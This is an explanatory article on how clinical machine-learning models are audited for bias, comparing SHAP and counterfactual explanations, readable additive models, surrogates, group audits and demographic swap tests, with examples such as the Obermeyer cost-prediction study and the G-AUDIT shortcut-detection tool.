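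$$\text{eff}(a, G) = \frac{\text{people in } G \text{ whose decision improves after change } a}{\text{people in } G}$$

where *G* stands for the group of people with an unfavourable decision, not for the hospital model's input. If the change is "give this patient a borderline lab result", it produces a flag for all 300 unflagged patients in group 1 and for none of the 400 in group 0. Nobody would want to make a patient's lab result worse, but the comparison describes the model clearly: someone in group 0 has to look sicker to get a flag.

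This avoids a problem with averages. Earlier researchers compared groups by the average cost of the changes people would need to make to get a better decision. Kavouras and colleagues show how this can mislead, using an example of ten employees whom a company's AI system rejected for promotion. The average cost is 2 for one racial group and 2.2 for the other, which suggests unfairness to the second group. But that group's average is higher only because one employee has a cost of 6. If changes that cost more than 2 are unrealistic, 80% of the second group can still reach promotion, compared with 60% of the first, so the system appears to be unfair to the first group instead.

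FACTS also searches for subgroups in which a change helps one demographic group more than another, so it could report the problem in ward A even if nobody suspected the wards. The search still needs a record of each person's demographic group, and a difference between groups may come partly from the explanations themselves. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), another survey, cites an experiment in which slight changes to the input altered the counterfactuals more for minority groups. Testing one fixed change on everybody should be less prone to this instability than searching for a separate counterfactual for each person.

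### A model for opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP values alongside a group audit. Many people who take methadone or a similar medication for opioid addiction leave treatment early, and clinics lack the resources to give everyone extra support. Wang and colleagues trained four models to predict who would drop out, using records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes that ended in the United States between 2015 and 2019. The 25 inputs included race, age, employment, region and drug use. The most accurate model, made of decision trees, was only moderately good. Given a patient who dropped out and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who dropped out about 69% of the time.

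The group audit found a large racial gap. Among patients who did not drop out, the model wrongly flagged about 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients, calculated from the difference and ratio that Wang and colleagues report. Among patients who did drop out, it correctly flagged about 79% of Black patients and 56% of White patients. If a flag leads to extra help, the model therefore misses a larger share of the White patients who need it, but if a flag leads to monitoring and suspicion, a larger share of Black patients face them without cause.

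Wang and colleagues then plotted the SHAP values for race. These were mostly positive for Black patients and mostly negative for White patients, so the model was using recorded race to raise one group's predicted risk and lower the other's. The error rates could not have shown this, because a gap in errors could have come entirely from other inputs.

But the SHAP values did not show what would happen if race were removed. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models without the demographic inputs, accuracy barely changed and gaps between groups remained, which suggests that other inputs were acting as proxies. To look for these proxies, they compared the patients whom the model had wrongly flagged. Of the Black patients, 84% were unemployed and 91% had used heroin, compared with 73% and 81% of the White patients. This is weak evidence about the model, because the two groups may differ in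 these ways whether or not the model flags them. Comparing the two groups' SHAP values for employment and heroin use would have been a more direct test.

Early dropout was also recorded more often for Black patients, in about 60% of their episodes compared with 53% of White patients'. As with women's income in the loan simulation, SHAP values cannot show how much of that difference comes from causes such as hard-to-reach clinics. Giving some training cases more weight cut the racial gap in false alarms from 27 percentage points to about 3 in the tree model, but corrections of this kind often raised the error rate for at least one group.

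### Clustering explanations

Comparing groups works only if an auditor knows which groups to compare. Clustering people by their explanations can find groups without that knowledge. Lundberg and colleagues grouped the people in their mortality data by their SHAP values and found sets of people who had similar risks for similar reasons.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) combined explanations of many image classifications to look for spurious signals. A *spurious signal* is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. For each image, they computed a heatmap by passing the model's score backwards through its calculations and dividing it among the pixels. A program then measured how similar the heatmaps were, linked each one to those most like it, and looked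 for clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside. A person then inspected the clusters.

The explanations for one model's horse images fell into four clusters. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by altering images. Removing the tag made the model much less confident that an image showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

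The same method revealed that a second model was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the images square. Researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object without noticing this fault.

There is good evidence that a collection of explanations can reveal what single ones do not. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain why reading heatmaps one at a time cannot rule out that a model relies on a spurious signal. An image without the signal will have a sensible heatmap even if the model relies on the signal whenever it is present.

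Clustering is less dependable when the signal is subtle. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended the method to larger collections, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. Too few could merge a small faulty cluster with a large sensible one. Delzer and Bender tested the method on small datasets in which very few images broke the link between the spurious signal and the outcome. It worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. A slight effect of insurance status on a small group of patients would probably be much harder to find than a text tag in the corner of an image.

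### Counting biased explanations

An auditor might count how many explanations show a prediction relying on a suspect feature. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tried this with models that sort photographs into doctors and nurses. They trained five versions on photographs with different proportions of men and women in each occupation, and tested them on photographs with equal proportions. For each version they examined 200 heatmaps, and recorded a heatmap as biased if it focused on the face, hair or another feature associated with gender.

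Counting only the wrong predictions missed much of the bias. In the version trained on male doctors and female nurses, 19 of the 38 biased heatmaps belonged to correct predictions. A model that has learned to treat men as doctors will be right about male doctors, just as the hospital model correctly flags 50 borderline patients because they are in group 1. Error counts can also mislead when the test data contain far more people from one group, because that group may supply most of the errors even if the model is less accurate for the other.

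Tong and Kagal therefore counted biased heatmaps among all predictions. For a third measure, they calculated the share of biased heatmaps that accompanied wrong predictions and compared that share between men and women in the same occupation. The table shows the three measures alongside the actual gap in accuracy between men and women.

| Training photographs | Gap in accuracy (points) | Biased and wrong | Biased, right or wrong | Gap in error share (points) |
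|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors men, all nurses women | 19.4 | 9.5% | 19% | 59.6 |
| Mostly male doctors, female nurses | 3.7 | 6.5% | 20% | 15.7 |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 3.5% | 16% | 10.8 |
| Mostly female doctors, male nurses | 9.2 | 4.0% | 18% | 17.6 |
| All doctors women, all nurses men | 25.9 | 7.0% | 19% | 39.3 |

The full count corrected one mistake by including the correct predictions. But it put the share of biased heatmaps at 16% for the balanced model and barely higher for the other models, so it could not distinguish a nearly fair model from a very unfair one. This is partly because a heatmap centred on a face does not prove that the prediction would change with the person's gender. Without a balanced model for comparison, an auditor could not know how much of the 19% to ignore.

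The third measure came closest to ranking the models correctly, with only the two most biased ones swapped. But calculating it requires knowing whether each photograph shows a man or a woman, and an auditor who knows that could measure the gap in accuracy directly. Tong and Kagal concluded that all three measures did worse than a direct audit when only one attribute was in question. Their study was small and used an image model from 2012, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer systems.

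Analysts need group labels for patients as well. If the hospital had never recorded *G* and the model used the neighbourhood code, analysts could still calculate the average size of the code's SHAP values, 0.10, but not the 0.16 gap between the groups. In their ranking, the code would look like ordinary information about where patients live.

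## The case for models that can be read as a whole

Combining explanations gives a hospital a better summary of its model, but the model remains unreadable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should use such a model for high-stakes decisions if a readable one would do as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a *black box* if its formula is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. Readable alternatives include short lists of rules, points scores like those doctors already use, and sums of simple curves.

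### Why Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations

Rudin writes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model for every patient, the hospital could discard the model and use the explanation, which would itself be a readable model. Any simpler explanation must misdescribe the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether her patient is among the other 10%.

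This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate the model. It is weaker against SHAP values, which do not predict what the model will do for other patients and were all correct in the hospital example. Rudin also objects that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much, and this objection does apply to SHAP values. In her example, two heatmaps of the same photograph look almost identical, although one is meant to explain why the image might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute.

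Rudin's main example of a needless black box is COMPAS, a commercial score, based on more than 130 factors, that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. She compares it with three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida, where their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads the rules can see, without an explanation method, that they rely on sex, because a 19-year-old man with no record gets a worse prediction than a woman with the same history.

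Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### One curve for every patient

For hospital records, one of the most useful readable forms is the *generalised additive model*, or GAM:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

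Here *E[y]* is the predicted chance of the outcome, and *g* usually converts it into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the outcome happens and the chance that it does not. β₀ is the baseline, and each *f* is a curve that training fits to one feature. To score a patient, the computer finds the height of each curve at her value for that feature, adds the heights to the baseline and converts the total back into a chance.

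A curve can have almost any shape, but its height at age 70 is the same for every 70-year-old, whatever else is in their records. The hospital model already has this form, without the conversion to log odds. If each curve averages zero across the patients, the curve for the lab result has heights of −0.12, +0.08 and +0.28, and the curve for group has heights of −0.10 and +0.10. These are the SHAP values from the first table, but two small graphs show them for all 1,000 patients, including the 50 the model missed. A reader who knows the threshold can work out that every borderline patient's flag depends on group.

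A plain GAM could not represent the two-ward hospital, because the effect of group there depends on the ward. To capture effects like this, researchers often add terms for pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. The map for group and ward would have two cells at +0.10 and two at −0.10. The curve for group alone would be flat at zero, so a reader who skipped the heat maps would not see that the model uses group.

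### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But the project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

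The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records therefore reflected the risk of death with this care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without it. Hospitals relying on a model that learned this pattern could have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

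The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by removing the asthma input, but they had no way to know what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model with one weight per feature, where they could change the asthma weight by hand.

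Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same research, about 11% of whom had died. The model had 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and a doctor could repair the model by deleting or redrawing the graph. Other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspected they had the same cause.

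*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes pneumonia records from 1989 to estimate the size of these effects. The odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain. These estimates varied little with the type of model. A readable model therefore learns the dangerous pattern as easily as a black box does, but its advantage is that someone can find and remove it.

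A review of single cases might have missed the asthma effect. For a patient who would otherwise have an 11% risk of death, cutting the odds by 20% lowers the risk to about 9%, a small change among 46 features. Because the effect lowers the score, reviewers who read only high-risk cases would also seldom see it. The 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues also describes a hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms. There were too many to print, so the paper shows three patients and, for each, the six terms that added most to the risk. A term that lowered the risk, as asthma did, would not appear in such a list.

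A plot of everyone's SHAP values would also have had a row for asthma, so a readable model has a smaller advantage over combined explanations. The advantage is mainly that the curves are the model. They do not depend on a choice of comparison group, and changing a curve changes the predictions.

### Simple models that imitate complex ones

A *global surrogate* is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates a black box. An analyst trains it on the black box's outputs for many cases. *Fidelity* measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's. A surrogate can be a GAM, but the black box still makes the decisions, so the GAM's curves describe those decisions only as accurately as the GAM imitates the black box.

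Fidelity can be high overall and much lower for one group. Suppose the surrogate for the hospital model is the rule "flag anyone with a high lab result", whose overall agreement is 90%. It agrees with the model for everyone in group 0 but for only 80% of group 1. It also gives 100 flags to each group, although the real model gives group 1 twice as many as group 0. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that the two errors are linked:

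$$(\bar E_1 - \bar E_0) - (\bar B_1 - \bar B_0) = \bar r_1 - \bar r_0$$

For each group, *B̄* is the share of people the black box flags, *Ē* is the share the surrogate flags, and *r̄* is the average of the surrogate's output minus the black box's. In the example, the surrogate shows no gap in flag rates and the black box's gap is 0.20, so the left side is −0.20. On the right side, *r̄* is −0.20 in group 1 and zero in group 0.

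A surrogate can also make a model appear to use race when it does not. Rudin suspects that this happened when ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS. The linear model gave weight to race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and the weight on race could have made up for curves that the linear model could not fit. This is hard to check because the COMPAS formula is secret.

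Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity on four datasets. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions as the black boxes, without giving them the group labels under study. They then explained these models with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates (a GAM and a small decision tree). The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the black box was a neural network.

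| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | GAM surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps for law students are large enough to make an average fidelity score misleading. The gaps for intensive care patients are small, but a surrogate can easily agree with a model when most of the model's predictions are the same. On a measure of how well the surrogate ranked patients, the gap between men and women reached 8.1 points for a tree that imitated logistic regression. The intensive care data was also the only clinical dataset, and the comparison did not cover race or insurance status.

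SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, as its mathematics guarantees, but gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features. Retraining the tree surrogates on equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps. These gaps cannot arise if the GAM makes the decisions itself, because it is then not imitating another model.

### What a reader can still miss

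A curve shows how much weight a feature has, but not whether the feature is a proxy. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' activity, their health insurance and how soon they sought care. If so, part of the curve labelled "age" reflects insurance, but the graph does not show this, and readers have to think of it themselves. The neighbourhood code in the hospital example would have the same problem.

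Separate curves for each group can help if the hospital recorded group membership. Lengerich and colleagues drew them for men and women using blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Men's risk changed more sharply near 40 mg/dL, while women's rose continuously from 30 to 50. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors followed a round-number treatment threshold more strictly for men.

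Correlated features cause a different problem, because they can share or swap weight. Suppose the hospital model includes both group membership *G* and a neighbourhood code *C* that always has the same value. Then

$$\text{Score} = 0.10 + 0.40L + aG + (0.20 - a)C$$

gives every patient the same score whatever number *a* is. With *a* at 0.20 the model appears to use only group, with *a* at zero it appears to use only neighbourhood, and with *a* at −0.10 membership of group 1 appears to lower the risk. The training method may settle on any of these.

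Real features seldom match perfectly, but correlation can be enough to cause the same problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features. When they replaced one of the three with a correlated feature, the typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either set of curves. Some training methods remove redundant features, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice between two identical features is arbitrary. If the method dropped *G* and kept *C*, group membership would disappear from the graphs without changing anyone's score. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models of similar accuracy, which would at least reveal that the weight can shift between features.

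The model's size is also a problem, because nobody will study 4,456 graphs with care. Lengerich and colleagues wrote a program that searches curves for sudden jumps and reversals, which makes the task more manageable. But a yes-or-no feature such as asthma has only two points on its graph, too few to show either pattern, so someone would still have to look at that graph.

### The cost in accuracy

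Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She makes this claim mainly about data with meaningful features, such as the columns of a hospital record. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models exposed faults in the data, which led to larger gains.

Recent clinical evidence mostly supports her. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used 387,407 emergency visits to predict which patients a hospital would admit. Their readable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with pair terms, built by computer from many small decision trees. They tested it on 77,481 visits from a later period. Two hours into the visit, the EBM ranked an admitted patient above one sent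 home 81.7% of the time. A black box of boosted trees did so 82.1% of the time, and logistic regression 74.2%. The black box's lead over the EBM was statistically significant but amounts to four more correct rankings per thousand pairs.

Broader comparisons also find no general penalty for using readable models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither generalised additive models (GAMs) nor neural networks consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, although this lead shrank over time. Many of the networks were small, which probably made the GAMs look better by comparison.

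Making a model more accurate can also make it harder to read. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model on 300 datasets. The model ranked 7th of 32 methods for classification and 11th of 29 for predicting quantities, and it lost less accuracy than a leading black box when the test cases came from regions missing from the training data. But it includes every pair of features, which would mean 1,035 heat maps for the 46 pneumonia features, compared with the ten that Caruana and colleagues used.

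A hospital may need to try several readable methods. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, as a flag does.

Developers sometimes choose a black-box model even when a simpler one does about as well. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* (2025) reports that LASSO, a linear method that drops unhelpful features, performed comparably to boosted trees. The developers chose the trees, partly because the trees can handle missing values and partly because SHAP could explain their predictions. Rudin's proposed ban might have ruled out this choice, but a regulator would first have to decide how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal. With enough patients, even the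 tiny difference in the emergency study is statistically significant.

Models that can be read as a whole are much harder to build for images and free text. A curve is useful only if its feature means the same thing in every case, as age does. The same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and background in another, and the word "asthma" in a doctor's note means something different after "no". A hospital can turn notes into named features first, as the readmission model did with summaries of doctors' notes, but then the step that produces the features also needs checking. Rudin accepts that readability is harder to define for images, where neural networks have brought large gains in accuracy, but argues that designers can build in some readability without losing accuracy. She also cites a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine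 and not the patient's condition; in a table, the type of machine would have been a column with its own curve.

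## The case for testing the model's behaviour directly

Reading every curve in a model cannot show how many sick people it misses in each group, because that depends on patients' outcomes as well as the formula. A readable formula also doesn't guarantee fairness. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) compares two models on simulated patients, with gender bias built into the data. The gap between men and women was 0.256 for a logistic regression, which is readable, and 0.055 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. The random forest's gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

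Some researchers therefore want hospitals to measure bias instead of inferring it from explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable. They warned that current explanation methods can mislead doctors about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation as a more direct way to make a model safe. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in helping people audit and monitor these systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks.

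Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) reached a similar view in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*. Two of the three worked for H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software, including explanation tools. One of the paper's guidelines is that explanation "is not a frontline fairness tool". In US lending, insurance and hiring, the law generally keeps demographic features out of models, so an attribution cannot give them a score. Even when a model uses them, explanations may fail to detect bias. Hall and colleagues recommend testing for bias first, then using explanations to understand the results.

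### Group audits

For a full group audit, an auditor needs each patient's score, demographic group and actual outcome. Besides comparing flag rates and error rates, she can check *calibration*, which means asking whether a given score corresponds to the same level of need in both groups:

$$E[Y \mid R, G=0] = E[Y \mid R, G=1]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *R* is the score and *E* is the average. The hospital model fails this check. Among patients with a score of 0.30, half of those in group 0 need care and none of those in group 1 do. Among patients with a score of 0.50, everyone in group 0 needs care and only half of group 1 does. The check does not depend on the hospital's threshold, so it would reveal the problem before the hospital chooses one.

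A model can pass one fairness comparison and fail another. Hall and colleagues tested a credit model that gave women favourable decisions at 89% of the rate for men. That satisfies the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a ratio below 80% raises concern. But among people the model expected to repay, women defaulted only 79% as often as men. Hall and colleagues suggest that men may have been getting credit they could not repay, possibly at the expense of women. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would have missed the difference in defaults. In most real populations, no model can satisfy every fairness measure at once, so someone has to decide which errors matter most for the decision being made.

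### Demographic swap tests

A demographic swap test does not require outcomes. An auditor can run it on every patient and count how often the flag changes:

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{\text{patients whose flag changes when } G \text{ changes}}{\text{all patients tested}}$$

In the hospital model, the flag changes for all 200 borderline patients and none of the other 800, so the result is 20%. This test measures reliance directly, whereas a group audit measures its possible consequences. Researchers also use the test on language models by changing how a written case describes the patient.

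A swap test cannot detect reliance on the group if the developers have replaced *G* with the neighbourhood code, because the model has no group input to swap. A group audit still can if the hospital has recorded people's groups elsewhere. If the code matches the group nine times out of ten, both for people who need care and for people who don't, the model flags about 70% of the people in need in group 0 and 97% in group 1. In the two-ward hospital, by contrast, a swap test finds the reliance but a hospital-wide audit does not.

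Swapping can also create patients who could not exist, such as a man with a recorded pregnancy. The model never saw such patients in training, so its scores for them may not reflect how it scores real men.

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on one model in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*. The model used boosted trees and records of 173,856 visits to predict which emergency patients would wait at least 30 minutes. Wang and colleagues first compared the model's errors between groups.

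| Patients | Long waits the model missed | Short waits it predicted would be long | Pairs of visits ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 24% | 26% | 81% |
| Women | 18% | 33% | 81% |
| White | 24% | 25% | 81% |
| Black | 24% | 26% | 81% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 38% | 81% |
| Insured | 23% | 26% | 82% |
| Uninsured | 17% | 35% | 80% |

Given one long wait and one short, the model ranked the pair correctly at nearly the same rate in each group, so an audit that used only this measure would have found almost no difference. The model's errors did differ a good deal between groups, as it missed fewer long waits among Hispanic patients but raised more false alarms about them.

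Wang and colleagues then recoded all the women as men, and in separate runs recoded Black and Hispanic patients as White and uninsured patients as insured. They write that the rate of missed long waits improved, but it was 21% in their figures before and after every swap. Recorded sex, race and insurance therefore seem to have had little overall influence on the predictions. The gaps between groups could come from other inputs, such as language and how the patient arrived, or from real differences in waiting. Hispanic patients waited at least 30 minutes on 54% of their visits, compared with 44% for White patients.

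However, overall rates can hide changes in individual predictions during a swap test. If an auditor recoded everyone in group 0 of the hospital example as group 1, the model would flag another 100 borderline patients. Half of these flags would be correct and half would be false alarms, so overall accuracy would stay at 90%, but the rate of missed patients would fall from 17% to zero. Nothing similar happened in the emergency department. That makes a large effect in one direction unlikely, but some visits could have gained a prediction of a long wait while others lost one. Counting the changed predictions would have shown whether this happened.

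### A model that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is probably the best-known group audit in medicine. It examined a commercial model that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

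The model predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the same score, the Black patients had about the same costs as the White patients but were considerably sicker. They had more chronic conditions and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease.

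| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Costs the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The model predicted costs, as it was trained to do, about equally well for Black and White patients, so auditors who compared its scores only with costs would have concluded that it was fair. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

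To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the threshold were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is optimistic for a real model, which would have to predict patients' conditions, because the simulation used their actual conditions.

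A second experiment better shows what a new target could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models without race, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was modestly worse at predicting costs. Its highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

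The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. The trade publication HealthExec reports that this reduced the bias by 84%, while Chicago Booth reports 86%.

Healthcare Finance News quoted a statement that defended the model and called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" because doctors were also supposed to use their own knowledge of each patient. Doctors made the final decisions for most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

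### Why an explanation would not have revealed the wrong target

Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One had medical costs of $9,000 last year, and the other, who had trouble getting appointments, had costs of $6,000. The model gives the second patient a lower score, and her SHAP values show that her low past costs brought it down. This explanation is true, and it looks sensible because people with low costs one year tend to have low costs the next.

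The explanation has no entry for race, because race is not an input. It also has no entry for the target, so the SHAP values would be the same whether the score was a good or bad measure of need. To find the fault, someone has to compare the scores with a measure of health that the developers did not use as the target.

Explaining every patient's score would not solve this. Averaging SHAP values by racial group could show that past costs lowered Black patients' scores relative to those of equally sick White patients, but only if the analyst had already decided to compare patients by how sick they were. A readable model would have the same problem, because its curve for past costs would correctly show that higher past spending predicts higher future spending.

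A reader of either model could still have noticed that the score predicted cost and asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* tells reviewers to ask this kind of question about any model. Reviewers can raise it from a description of the model alone, but they need data on patients' health to find out how much harm the choice does.

### Small attributions and unequal accuracy

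A study from Finland shows that a model can perform worse for poorer people even when socioeconomic features contribute little to its predictions. In *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland*, Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on national records to predict who would die within a year. The data covered 5.4 million people and more than 8,000 features, including diagnoses, operations, drugs, pensions and benefits. In 94.4% of pairs of one person who died and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the person who died. A model using only age and sex did so in 89.7% of pairs.

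Vabalas and colleagues averaged the sizes of the Shapley values for each category of feature. Operations and hospital diagnoses had the largest values, and socioeconomic features had much less influence. Of the 100 most influential features that were reasonably common, 48 were hospital diagnoses, 39 were operations, nine were drug purchases, four came from primary care and none came from socioeconomic records. In a separate test, which scrambled all the features outside one category at a time, the socioeconomic features also ranked last.

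They then compared accuracy between groups. Among people over 65, the model ranked pairs correctly 82.4% of the time for those with the lowest pensions and 87.4% of the time for those with the highest. It was also less accurate for people who were unmarried, had immigrated or had a mental health diagnosis, and even less accurate for people in several of these groups at once. The simple model with age and sex had no significant gaps of this kind.

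These findings are compatible because a Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the prediction, while accuracy depends on how well the prediction matches what happens. Suppose the hospital in the invented example drops *G* and uses the lab result alone, but the lab test often gives a normal reading for seriously ill people in group 0. The model will miss many of those people, yet group membership will have no SHAP value because it is not an input.

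Something similar may have happened in Finland, although Vabalas and colleagues could not find the cause. The gap remained when they retrained the model without pension data, so it did not come from direct use of pensions. It also remained when they matched people for age and sex. People with low pensions had about as many medical records as people with high ones. The gap arose mainly because the model was worse at identifying which people with low pensions would survive. One suggestion is that people with high pensions resemble each other more, so those who are about to die stand out.

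The gap in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model did not work equally well for poor and rich patients, but it does not show that the model relied on income. A committee that used the Shapley values to check for equal performance would have been misled.

### Tools that search for shortcuts

Auditors can test only for the features they think of. Two recent tools widen the search by proposing spurious signals, or shortcuts, that a model might rely on.

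Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a tool called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its formal publication in July 2026. G-AUDIT examines a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the year of a photograph, it calculates two numbers. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the outcome:

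$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

*H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the outcome *Y*, and *H(Y|A)* is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known. *Detectability* measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the risk model's input data. An attribute is a likely shortcut if it is highly detectable and knowing it greatly reduces the uncertainty about the outcome.

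Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most likely shortcuts were the year and the original size of the image, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera took it. The separate model could detect the original size from the resized images. To estimate how much damage such shortcuts could do, Drenkow and colleagues gave the images an artificial mark about as informative as these attributes. They trained a model on the marked images and then reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis. The model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign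 one fell by about 20 percentage points.

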